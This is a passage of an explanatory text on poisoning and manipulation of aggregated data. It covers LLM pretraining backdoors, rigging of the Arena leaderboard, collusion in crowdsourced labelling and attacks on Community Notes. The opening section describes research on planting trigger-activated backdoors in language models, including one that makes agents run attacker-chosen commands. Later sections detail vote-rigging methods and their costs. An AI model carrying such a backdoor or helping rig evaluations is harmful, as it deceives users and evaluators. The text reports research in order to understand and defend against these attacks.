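Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit or create. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker did, which would make larger models harder to poison.

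In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 false documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. Each false document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in gibberish.

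The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so α fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave a similar result. The number of false examples determined success, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

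The rule that damage depends on the contaminated share probably still holds here, but the share that matters is the one among documents containing the trigger. The trigger hardly ever appears in honest text, so α is close to 100% among those documents, and honest text gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger. The same thing happens in regression. If a yes-or-no variable is "no" in every honest record and "yes" only in the false ones, the false records alone determine its coefficient, however many honest records there are.

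For the same reason, the study does not show that 250 documents could change what a model has learned about a topic that millions of honest documents discuss. It tested only narrow behaviours, mainly producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. The researchers inserted the documents themselves, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text did, however, gradually weaken the language-switching backdoor.

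Two studies from 2026 address that last question and reach different answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, making an AI agent run a command the attacker chose. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained the models as agents on clean data. The backdoor survived when false text made up 0.1% of the first-stage data. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

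However, that attack needed far more than 250 documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, even 0.1% poisoning succeeded on only about 10% of prompts for the largest model. With 2,500 false documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of false documents or their share of the text matters more for this kind of behaviour.

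*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted with false fine-tuning examples, that made models answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Later training on clean examples of which answers people prefer switched the backdoor off. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but it hardly affected their backdoor, which involved running commands. The difference may be that this collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with the second.

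If so, a developer can't count on later training to remove a backdoor that nobody has thought to train against. Voting would be impractical for large language models, because to withstand 250 false documents a developer would have to train a separate model on each of more than 500 slices of the data. Hu and colleagues instead recommend limiting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, which can work even when nobody knows the trigger.

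## How a few votes change a ranking

A ranking compiled from votes is also a fitted model. The best-known ranking of this kind for AI is on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Some models face stronger opponents than others, so ranking them by number of wins would be unfair. Arena instead uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

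### How votes become scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a score, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Contestants with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the stronger side a 73% chance. Software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. At those scores, the formula predicts each contestant's actual number of wins. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

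Suppose voters compare two models, A and B, 1,000 times, and A wins 505 to 495, the same split as in the earlier poll example. A's lead is ln(505/495) = 0.02, or 3.5 points on Arena's scale. Switching six votes from A to B puts B ahead by 0.7 points, so anyone who looks only at the ranks sees a new winner, even though the scores have hardly moved.

Gaps this small are common on real leaderboards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model had only a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which is a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. If a model wins about half its battles and a share α of its votes are false wins, its score rises by roughly 347α points. An α of 1% therefore adds 3.5 points, enough on average to move the model up about one place. Chance has a similar effect on new models. With n honest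 votes, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, or 11 points for a model with 1,000 votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the data-dropping method from the previous section to several leaderboards. Deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 into first place ahead of another. In the two deleted votes, the new leader had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

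MT-bench was the only AI leaderboard Huang and colleagues tested that withstood the deletion of 1% of its votes. Changing its top model took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes (2.7%). They suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the top model still took 40 deletions out of 2,400 votes (1.7%) when an AI judge replaced them. MT-bench also ranks only six models, compared with 64 in the Chatbot Arena data, so the scores of adjacent models are probably further apart.

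Someone outside the company can't delete votes, but adding them is nearly as effective. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that adding nine well-chosen votes to the same 57,477 changed the top model, as did reversing three existing votes. However, a real voter can't choose which models appear. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so an attacker would have to vote in many other battles to get the right pairs.

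### Campaigns of new votes

An attacker also has to recognise the unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer could tell whether a given model wrote it with about 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears. Raising one of the top five models by one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and raising the fifth to first took 3,127. To see the fifth-placed model that often, though, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts.

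*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by voting in every battle, including those without the favoured model. Using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, the paper found that a few hundred new votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes, an α of about 1.3%, voting only for the favoured model raised it by an average of four places, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

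Those figures are for an attacker who recognises every model. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the gain from voting in every battle fell to between four and six places. The favoured models started at around 92nd place on average, and a climb from there matters less commercially than one from second to first.

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested similar attacks on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Their program calculated which vote in each new battle would help the favoured model most. With up to 10,000 added votes (an α of about 9%), some models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the data set. The easiest models to move were those that scored just below a cluster of other models.

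As with polls, the attacker's share of the votes matters more than the number of false votes. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the data set from a quarter to twice its original size, the same percentage of false votes produced about the same gain. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

### Why votes on other models help

Votes between two rivals help a third model because the Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. The winner is the candidate with the best average record against all the others. If voters compare every pair of models equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry score is the same as ranking by total wins, so a rival's wins over weak models count as much as its wins over the favourite.

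Suppose voters compare each pair of A, B and C 100 times. B beats A 54 to 46, A beats C 66 to 34, and B beats C 60 to 40. Ranked by total wins, B is first with 114, A second with 112 and C third with 74. If an attacker switches three votes from B to C, B drops to 111 wins and A takes the lead. The attacker has changed 1% of the votes, none of them involving A, and B still beats A head to head.

This suggests a simple rule of voting for the favoured model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, this rule raised models by up to 15 places and lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more elaborate calculation. Min and colleagues tested the extreme case in which the favoured model appeared in no new battles, and it still rose by five or six places.

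### Moving a model without a false vote

Adding another contestant can also change the order. In the three-model example, suppose somebody enters an exact copy of C that gets the same results as C against A and B. A now has 46 + 66 + 66 = 178 wins and B has 54 + 60 + 60 = 174, so A leads, even though every voter has been sincere. The copy helps A because A beats C more often than B does, and results against C now count twice.

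Choosing the prompts has a similar effect. If a company's model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask questions in Hungarian and vote honestly for the better answer. The model will win more often than it would with typical prompts, even if supporters can't tell which answers are from that model.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated both methods on the same 55 models.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise, in places |
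|---|---|---|
| False votes, best choice calculated each time | up to 10,000 votes | 20 |
| False votes, simple rule | up to 10,000 votes | 15 |
| Copies of another model | up to 10 copies | 15 |
| Favourable prompts | up to 10,000 honest votes | 15 |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | both of the above | 45 |

The last three rows probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The simulated copies repeated the original model's results exactly, including its good and bad luck, while a real copy would collect new votes. The simulated prompts also repeated existing battles, sometimes from languages with only a few dozen. Models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which suggests that some of their apparent advantage was luck magnified by repetition.

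A company can also enter copies of its own model. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it collects its own random set of votes and the company benefits from whichever copy scores highest. They prove that entering copies can help the company even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If scores have a standard error of 11 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will score about six points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 20 about 20 points too high.

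How much companies have gained from this is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few providers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score, and that one provider tested 27. It estimates that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, objects that the simulation behind that estimate did not use the Bradley–Terry model, and puts the gain at about a tenth as much. The rebuttal seems to be right for identical copies with a few thousand votes each, since the standard-error formula gives roughly ten points. But ten points can move a model up three places near the top. Scores would vary more among versions that really differ, although the highest score would then partly reflect a better model.

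### Logins, rate limits and checks on voters

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* gives a formula for the cost of a voting campaign. If an attack needs N actions and each account can perform m of them before the site blocks it, the cost is

(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier.

The researchers estimate that the classifier costs $440, which is nearly the full cost of the attack if there are no defences. Logins raise the price of an account, and rate limits reduce m. Suppose accounts cost $1 and each can submit 100 prompts. The 206,000 prompts needed to lift the fifth model to first would take 2,060 accounts, bringing the total cost to $2,500 with the classifier. That is a small sum for a company whose sales depend on its rank. Logins and rate limits also hinder campaigns of favourable prompts, but they don't prevent copies,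 which a company submits openly.

Requiring a CAPTCHA for each vote raises the attacker's cost per action. Refusing repeated prompts also raises it, because the attacker needs a new classifier for each prompt, which the study estimates would cost $2.20. At that price, the same attack would cost more than $450,000. That figure is probably too high, because Min and colleagues built one classifier that also worked on prompts it had not seen. On real answers from Chatbot Arena, it identified the model correctly in 22 to 30 of 30 cases.

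To detect false votes directly, the site compares each user's votes with what the current scores predict and flags users whose votes differ too much. This catches people who always vote for one model and choose at random otherwise. It misses those who copy the public ranking in battles that don't matter to them. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users who follow its errors, but then honest readers would also get a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted in every battle could cut the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of the votes normally. This reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%.

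They also tried discarding individual votes for models that were expected to lose. Even when the filter removed every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the model the attackers favoured still rose six or seven places. Such a filter also discards sincere votes for underdogs, which are the votes that would show a model is underrated.

### Hiding identities and limiting copies

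Keeping the models anonymous until after the vote makes false voting harder. Arena also discards votes when a user tries to get a model to reveal its name. But this filter can't stop someone from using a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. A company can recognise its own model even better by logging the answers its servers produce and looking for a match, or by hiding a statistical pattern in the text. Attacks that use favourable prompts or copies of a model don't require the attacker to identify which model wrote an answer.

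Limits on similar entries are the main defence against copies. According to The Decoder, *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls for Arena to limit how many versions a company can submit at once and to keep every tested version visible. Such a limit requires a definition of similarity, though, and companies often have good reasons to release several related models.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this problem. Each company ranks its own models in advance. If the votes give a model a higher score than one the company ranked above it, both receive the lower of the two scores. A copy that scores well by luck then can't raise the company's position. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, so it doesn't cover copies that exploit one model's particular weakness against another, as in the example with A, B and C.

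Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering that attack by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In their simulation, this reduced the largest rise that copies produced from 15 places to eight, but slightly increased the average rise. To counter favourable prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Arena would then have to decide whether Hungarian prompts deserve as much weight as English ones, and an attacker could look for a different grouping to exploit.

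### Confidence intervals instead of single ranks

A leaderboard can treat two models as tied when the confidence intervals around their scores overlap. This gives less advantage to copies of a model that score well by luck, and it stops a handful of votes from producing a new winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that putting one model clearly above another, with no overlap, took about 13 times as many vote changes on average as reversing their order. Altering fewer than 5% of the votes still changed several leaderboards.

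Intervals give little protection against a larger campaign because they measure only sampling error. For a model with 10,000 votes, the 95% interval extends about seven points each way, and an α of 2% (about 200 votes) moves the score that far. With 100,000 votes, the interval shrinks to about two points each way, and an α of 0.6% (about 620 votes) is enough to move the score outside it. The attacker needs more votes with the larger total, but the narrower interval makes the false score look more certain.

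### What the operators have changed

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because a careful attacker could easily avoid detection. The developers already had bot protection and rate limits and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes. In July 2025 the company strengthened its filter for prompts that ask about identity, which removes less than 4% of votes, and its limit on very common prompts, which removes about 10%. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently and extended the removal of duplicates to its image and video rankings, with little effect on the order of the models. Since March 2026, only the person who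 wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos, whereas previously other members of an online community could vote too.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. The extra votes make a campaign of any given size less effective. Arena found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and that models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers in the chat had an advantage. It now corrects the scores for both biases.

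LMArena has not adopted a strict limit on how many versions a provider may test. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the bias from choosing the best version disappears quickly as new votes arrive, and promised to state openly that every provider may test several. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this. Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes should remove most of the advantage of a version that scored well by luck, but the company may already have had its publicity by then.

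Arena is stricter about companies that test one model and release another. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to update their rules. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

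Arena announced in July 2025 that wider confidence intervals would produce more ties in its ranking, but Hays and colleagues report that by March 2026 the ranking did not allow any.

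## Judging crowd workers by their record

Arena looks for suspicious patterns in how each user has voted, and crowdsourcing systems take this idea much further. On Mechanical Turk, one worker may label hundreds of photographs, and several workers label each photograph. The manager who pays for the labels can give more weight to workers with better records. But the manager usually doesn't know the right answers, and so has to work out each worker's record from the same labels that the record is meant to check.

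### Guess the answers, score the workers, repeat

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard solution in 1979. The manager guesses the answers, scores each worker against the guesses, weights the workers by their scores, guesses again, and repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose five workers each answer the same eight yes-or-no questions. A, B and C are honest but make mistakes, while D and E answer at random. The manager starts with a majority vote, which is right on every question except the first, where C, D and E are all wrong. The manager then estimates each worker's accuracy, p, as (agreements + 1) / (questions + 2), where the extra numbers keep anyone from getting an infinite weight. A worker's weight is

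ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero for someone who is right half the time and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

| Worker | Questions answered wrongly | Agreed with majority vote | First weight | Final weight | Final weight if E copies D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| B | 5 | 6 of 8 | 0.85 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| D | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 5 of 8 | 0.41 | 0 | 2.20 |
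| E | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 of 8 | 0.41 | 0 | 2.20 |

With the first set of weights, A and B outvote the other three on question 1, by 1.69 to 1.66. All eight answers are now right, and when the manager scores the workers again, the weights of D and E fall to zero. The full Dawid–Skene method works the same way but uses a probability for each answer instead of a firm guess. It also estimates two accuracies per worker, one for questions whose right answer is "yes" and one for those whose right answer is "no".

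The last column shows what happens if E copies D's answers. D and E still know nothing, but they now need only one honest worker's mistake to win a majority vote, so the vote is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 4. D and E agree with the vote on seven questions out of eight, more than any honest worker does. Their combined weight is then 2.77, against 1.69 for the other three, so they also win question 6, where all the honest workers are right. After that, two colluders out of five (an α of 40%) decide every final answer. Half of those answers are wrong, and B, who got seven questions right, has a negative weight.

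The method fails here because it assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, two people who always agree are almost certainly both accurate. Bad workers who act separately do much less harm, even if they try to be wrong. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) reports simulations in which some workers were right only about 15% of the time. A majority vote was right on 71% of questions. Weighting workers by their past agreement with the consensus raised this to 78%, and probabilistic methods similar to Dawid–Skene reached 81 to 88%.

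Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared spam with collusion on four real data sets. They added artificial workers who answered every question until those workers supplied half of all the labels. When the added workers answered at random and independently, Dawid–Skene stayed accurate, as did GLAD, a method that also estimates how hard each question is. When the added workers all gave the same random answer to each question, both methods lost a lot of accuracy on all four.

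Giving less weight to workers who answer unusually many questions helped against the colluders, but that probably depended on how the simulated attack worked. In one data set, the average real worker answered about 49 of 800 questions, and each colluder answered all 800. If an attacker spread the same answers over 16 times as many accounts, those accounts would not stand out by the number of questions they answered.

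### Numerical answers

The counterpart for numbers is known as truth discovery. The manager estimates each answer as a weighted average of the workers' figures, and then gives each worker the weight

ln(all workers' total squared distance from the estimates / this worker's own squared distance).

These two steps also repeat until the figures settle.

Suppose ten people report the temperature in 20 towns. Nine are honest and typically miss by 2 degrees. If the tenth misses by 8 degrees in every town, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, weighting people by their records gives that person only about 1.4% of the total weight. But if the tenth person reports the correct temperature in 19 towns and adds 8 degrees in the last one, that person gets a higher weight than anyone else, about 11% of the total, because one large error counts for less than 20 ordinary ones. The estimate for the last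 town is then roughly 0.9 degrees too high. A plain average would have been 0.8 degrees too high, so the weighting has slightly helped the attacker.

### Workers who lie only when it matters

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into an attack on Dawid–Skene. The malicious workers agree with everyone else on questions where they could not change the outcome, which gives their answers more weight on closer questions. The attack uses a two-level optimisation, like the one used to poison regression models, to choose where they lie.

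One test used 2,134 photographs of smiles that 64 real workers had labelled as genuine or not. When malicious workers made up 27% of the total, they changed the final label of nearly half the photographs, while workers who always contradicted the consensus had little effect. Two malicious workers, each labelling 250 photographs, changed more than 10% of the labels. In a set of tweets labelled as positive or negative, the attack changed no more than about 2% of the labels. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph. Honest workers probably also disagree more about whether a smile is genuine, which leaves more close votes to overturn.

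Three years later, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) did the same to truth discovery in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. In one data set, 38 workers had rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. With an α of 10%, the attack typically moved the targeted ratings by about 10 points (an average squared distance of 93.69). In a test with an α of 20%, the malicious workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

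Both attacks are worst cases in which the attacker has read all the honest workers' answers, although weaker versions worked with only some of the answers. Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first is a variant of the median of means that sorts the answers before grouping them and weights the workers. It reduced the damage, but with an α of 30% the estimates in a set of weather data still moved by nearly 4 degrees. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It did better, but the manager has to know that there is an attack and how many workers are malicious.

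Sometimes a manager has no record to judge by, because they are asking a single question of people who have never answered one before. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study this case for equally accurate experts who each report "high" or "low". If at most k of them are malicious and k is a small enough share of the total, the best estimate under one common measure of error is a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports.

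### Test questions

A simple way to avoid relying on the crowd's consensus is to mix in questions whose answers the manager already knows. Someone guessing at random has a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten yes-or-no test questions right. Colluders gain nothing by agreeing on these questions unless they know the answers.

Workers who figure out which questions are tests can share the answers. Burke and Klein add that a worker may become less reliable after passing. Test questions also don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translating a paragraph.

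A worker who lies selectively is harder to catch. If they lie on a random 5% of questions, they have a 36% chance of answering 20 hidden test questions without an error. A worker who lies only about one company's products will pass every time, even without recognising the test questions, unless some of them are about those products.

### Reading skill from pairs of workers

Another approach uses the rate at which each pair of workers agrees. If a worker answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy p, define that worker's skill as s = 2p − 1, which is zero for guessing and one for perfection. When two workers make independent mistakes,

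2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Without knowing any of the right answers, the manager can calculate that A's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

A table has rank one if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Colluders put entries in the table that don't fit this pattern. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) gives an algorithm that recovers the honest workers' skills despite these entries. It estimates each worker's skill separately from each colleague, by dividing the pair's entry by the colleague's current estimated skill. It then discards the F highest and F lowest of these estimates, averages the rest, and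 repeats. Two colluders who always agree produce one suspiciously high estimate for each other, which the trimming can remove.

If no worker shares questions with more than F malicious colleagues, and the agreement rates are exact, the algorithm finds the honest workers' skills exactly as long as enough pairs of workers share questions. Even if every pair does, the condition allows only slightly under a quarter of the workers to be malicious. In experiments with added malicious workers, the algorithm outperformed 12 other methods. But it doesn't solve selective lying, because a worker who is right on 95% of questions and lies on the rest does have a high skill.

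Agreement rates also can't show which of two opposing groups is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, separate honest workers from malicious ones by the pattern of their agreement. To tell which group is honest, they need either an honest majority or one worker the manager already trusts.

### When most workers are malicious

A small amount of trusted information can be enough even when honest workers are a minority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection, such as the top 10% of a set of essays. Each worker rates a random selection of items, and the manager then rates a few random ones.

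The result has two main conditions. Honest workers' ratings must match the manager's on average, or at least put the items in roughly the same order, and their errors must be independent. The result holds even if the malicious workers collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave.

Let h be the honest share of workers (1 − α), β the fraction of items the manager wants to select, and t the loss of average quality the manager will accept, on a scale from zero to one. With equal numbers of workers and items, the method succeeds with at least 99% probability if the number of ratings is at least a constant times

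1 / (βh³t⁴) for each worker, and

ln(1 / (βht)) / (βt²) for the manager.

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, so a manager with a million workers needs no more checks than one with 100,000.

The method works because honest workers roughly agree on which items are best and so form one large group. If at least 20% of workers are honest, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. Malicious workers can form the other four, each with its own consistent but false favourites, but the manager can use a fixed number of random checks to find out which group's favourites are good. These checks are necessary when honest workers are a minority, because malicious workers could copy the honest group's behaviour exactly but with the items swapped around, and the manager couldn't tell from the ratings which group was honest.

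Two workers in a large crowd rarely rate the same item, so the groups can't be seen directly in the ratings. An algorithm first fills in the missing ratings, which is possible because a crowd with a few large groups has only a few distinct patterns of opinion.

The guarantee is more important in theory than in practice. Suppose 40% of workers are honest, and the manager wants the best half of the items and will accept a loss of 0.2. If the unspecified constants are one, the manager must check about 160 items, but each worker must rate about 20,000, which would take 54 hours at ten seconds each. Accepting a loss of only 0.1 would require 16 times as many ratings from each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's share of the work is close to the minimum possible, but think the workers' share could probably be reduced. The guarantee also covers only average quality, so an attacker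 may still get one bad item into a selection of thousands.

### Earning influence before using it

Systems that recommend films or articles can eventually check whether a recommendation was good, because the person who received it rates the item too. Most crowdsourcing managers have no such check. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, use the recipients' ratings to limit the total damage an account can do.

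Each rating shifts the system's prediction of how much a user will like an item. When that user later rates the item, the system calculates whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the account that sent it. On each new item, an account can do no more harm than the net good it has done so far plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The operator chooses c, the maximum total damage to tolerate, and n, the number of fake accounts to prepare for.

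With c = 10 and n = 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An account that has reduced prediction errors by 0.5 in total can later increase them by at most 0.51, so its net damage is never more than 0.01. Together, 1,000 such accounts can do at most 10 units of damage. Unlike most of the methods above, this one doesn't assume that a certain share of accounts is honest. It also limits selective liars, who have to help at least as much as they harm, apart from the allowance. But a unit of error counts the same on every item, so an attacker could gain influence on obscure films and use it on one whose success is worth money.

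This method puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because their first ratings hardly count. The information lost from each honest account is of order log(n/c), so preparing for 100,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000 doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami prove that no system with the same protection can do substantially better. If attackers can create unlimited fake accounts, a system that withstands them has to ignore honest raters too, so this method also depends on something making new accounts hard or expensive to create.

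The guarantee limits only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker might still use one rating to distort the predictions the system makes after more ratings arrive.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a related guarantee for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The guarantee limits the harm each malicious member can do, and it holds at the same time for several honest groups with incompatible tastes.

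### Community Notes

Community Notes is probably the most prominent system that weights people by their record. Users of the social network X write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta has adopted the same open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

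The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and the software calculates them from who agrees with whom. If they have the same sign, the formula predicts a higher rating. A note is published only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

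The software penalises large values of a note's helpfulness score, i_n, five times as heavily as large values of its viewpoint, f_n, so it attributes one-sided support mainly to viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Suppose 20 raters of average generosity all call a note helpful, μ is 0.17, and each rater's viewpoint is 0.7 or −0.7. If ten raters come from each side, the note's helpfulness score is (1 − 0.17) × 20/29 = 0.57, which is high enough to pass. If all 20 come from the same side, the score is 0.21 and the note's viewpoint is 0.75, so it fails both tests.

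This makes it hard for one political camp to push its own notes through, but a few raters can still block a note. If 16 of the 20 raters rate a note helpful, with equal support on both sides, its score is 0.43. Adding two "not helpful" ratings, one from each side, lowers the score to just under 0.40, so an α of 9% is enough to block this note.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. In one test, bad raters marked down every helpful note, without coordinating. Once they made up about 12% of raters, no helpful note was published. In another, bad raters marked down helpful notes from only one side and rated everything else honestly. Their effect became visible when they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they blocked every helpful note from that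 side while leaving the other side's notes almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, bad raters could block 90% of the targeted notes with as little as 5% of the rater pool.

The algorithm's filter removes anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. It caught most of the uncoordinated bad raters until they reached about 12%. Beyond that, their votes changed the decisions, so their ratings matched and the filter no longer removed them. D and E took over the same way in the five-worker example.

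These percentages come from a simulation, and nobody knows how many real raters coordinate. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. But the simulation assigned notes to raters at random, and real raters can choose which notes to rate. The average note had about 71 ratings, and 18 accounts could supply 20% of the ratings on such a note. They could probably also stay above the filter's two-thirds limit by rating other notes honestly.

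Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. But the algorithm's estimates of a note's viewpoint become less accurate during an attack, so the operator would need an independent way to classify the notes.

Attackers can also try to get a bad note published by posing as people from opposing sides. By the same arithmetic as above, ten accounts, five from each side, could give a score of 0.44 to a note that nobody else had rated. The accounts would first need rating histories that place them on opposite sides, and the note would still have to pass X's other checks. Laprevotte cites research showing that attackers can manipulate the algorithm by faking agreement in this way.

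Stricter rules against manipulation would mean that even fewer notes are published, and even later. Only about 9% of notes on X are published, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6% and considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend its pilot to more countries. X has raised some of its thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second model to publish notes that have fewer ratings.

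Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. The note must also still qualify after one more rating that opposes it as strongly as possible. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule selected 75% of the notes that X published, typically about an hour sooner, and added 35,945 others. The protection is modest because the standard version covers only one hostile rating. The rule also accepts notes with as few as about eight typical supporting ratings, which may make it easier to feign agreement.

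## Averaging long vectors when some are false

A rating or a label is a single value, but many systems combine vectors, which are lists of numbers such as one person's genetic measurements or the updates a phone sends to a shared model. Statisticians usually measure the error of an averaged vector by its straight-line distance from the truth, the square root of the sum of the squared errors across coordinates. By this measure, an error of only 0.14σ in each of 10,000 coordinates adds up to 0.14σ × √10,000 = 14σ.

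### Why the usual medians fail

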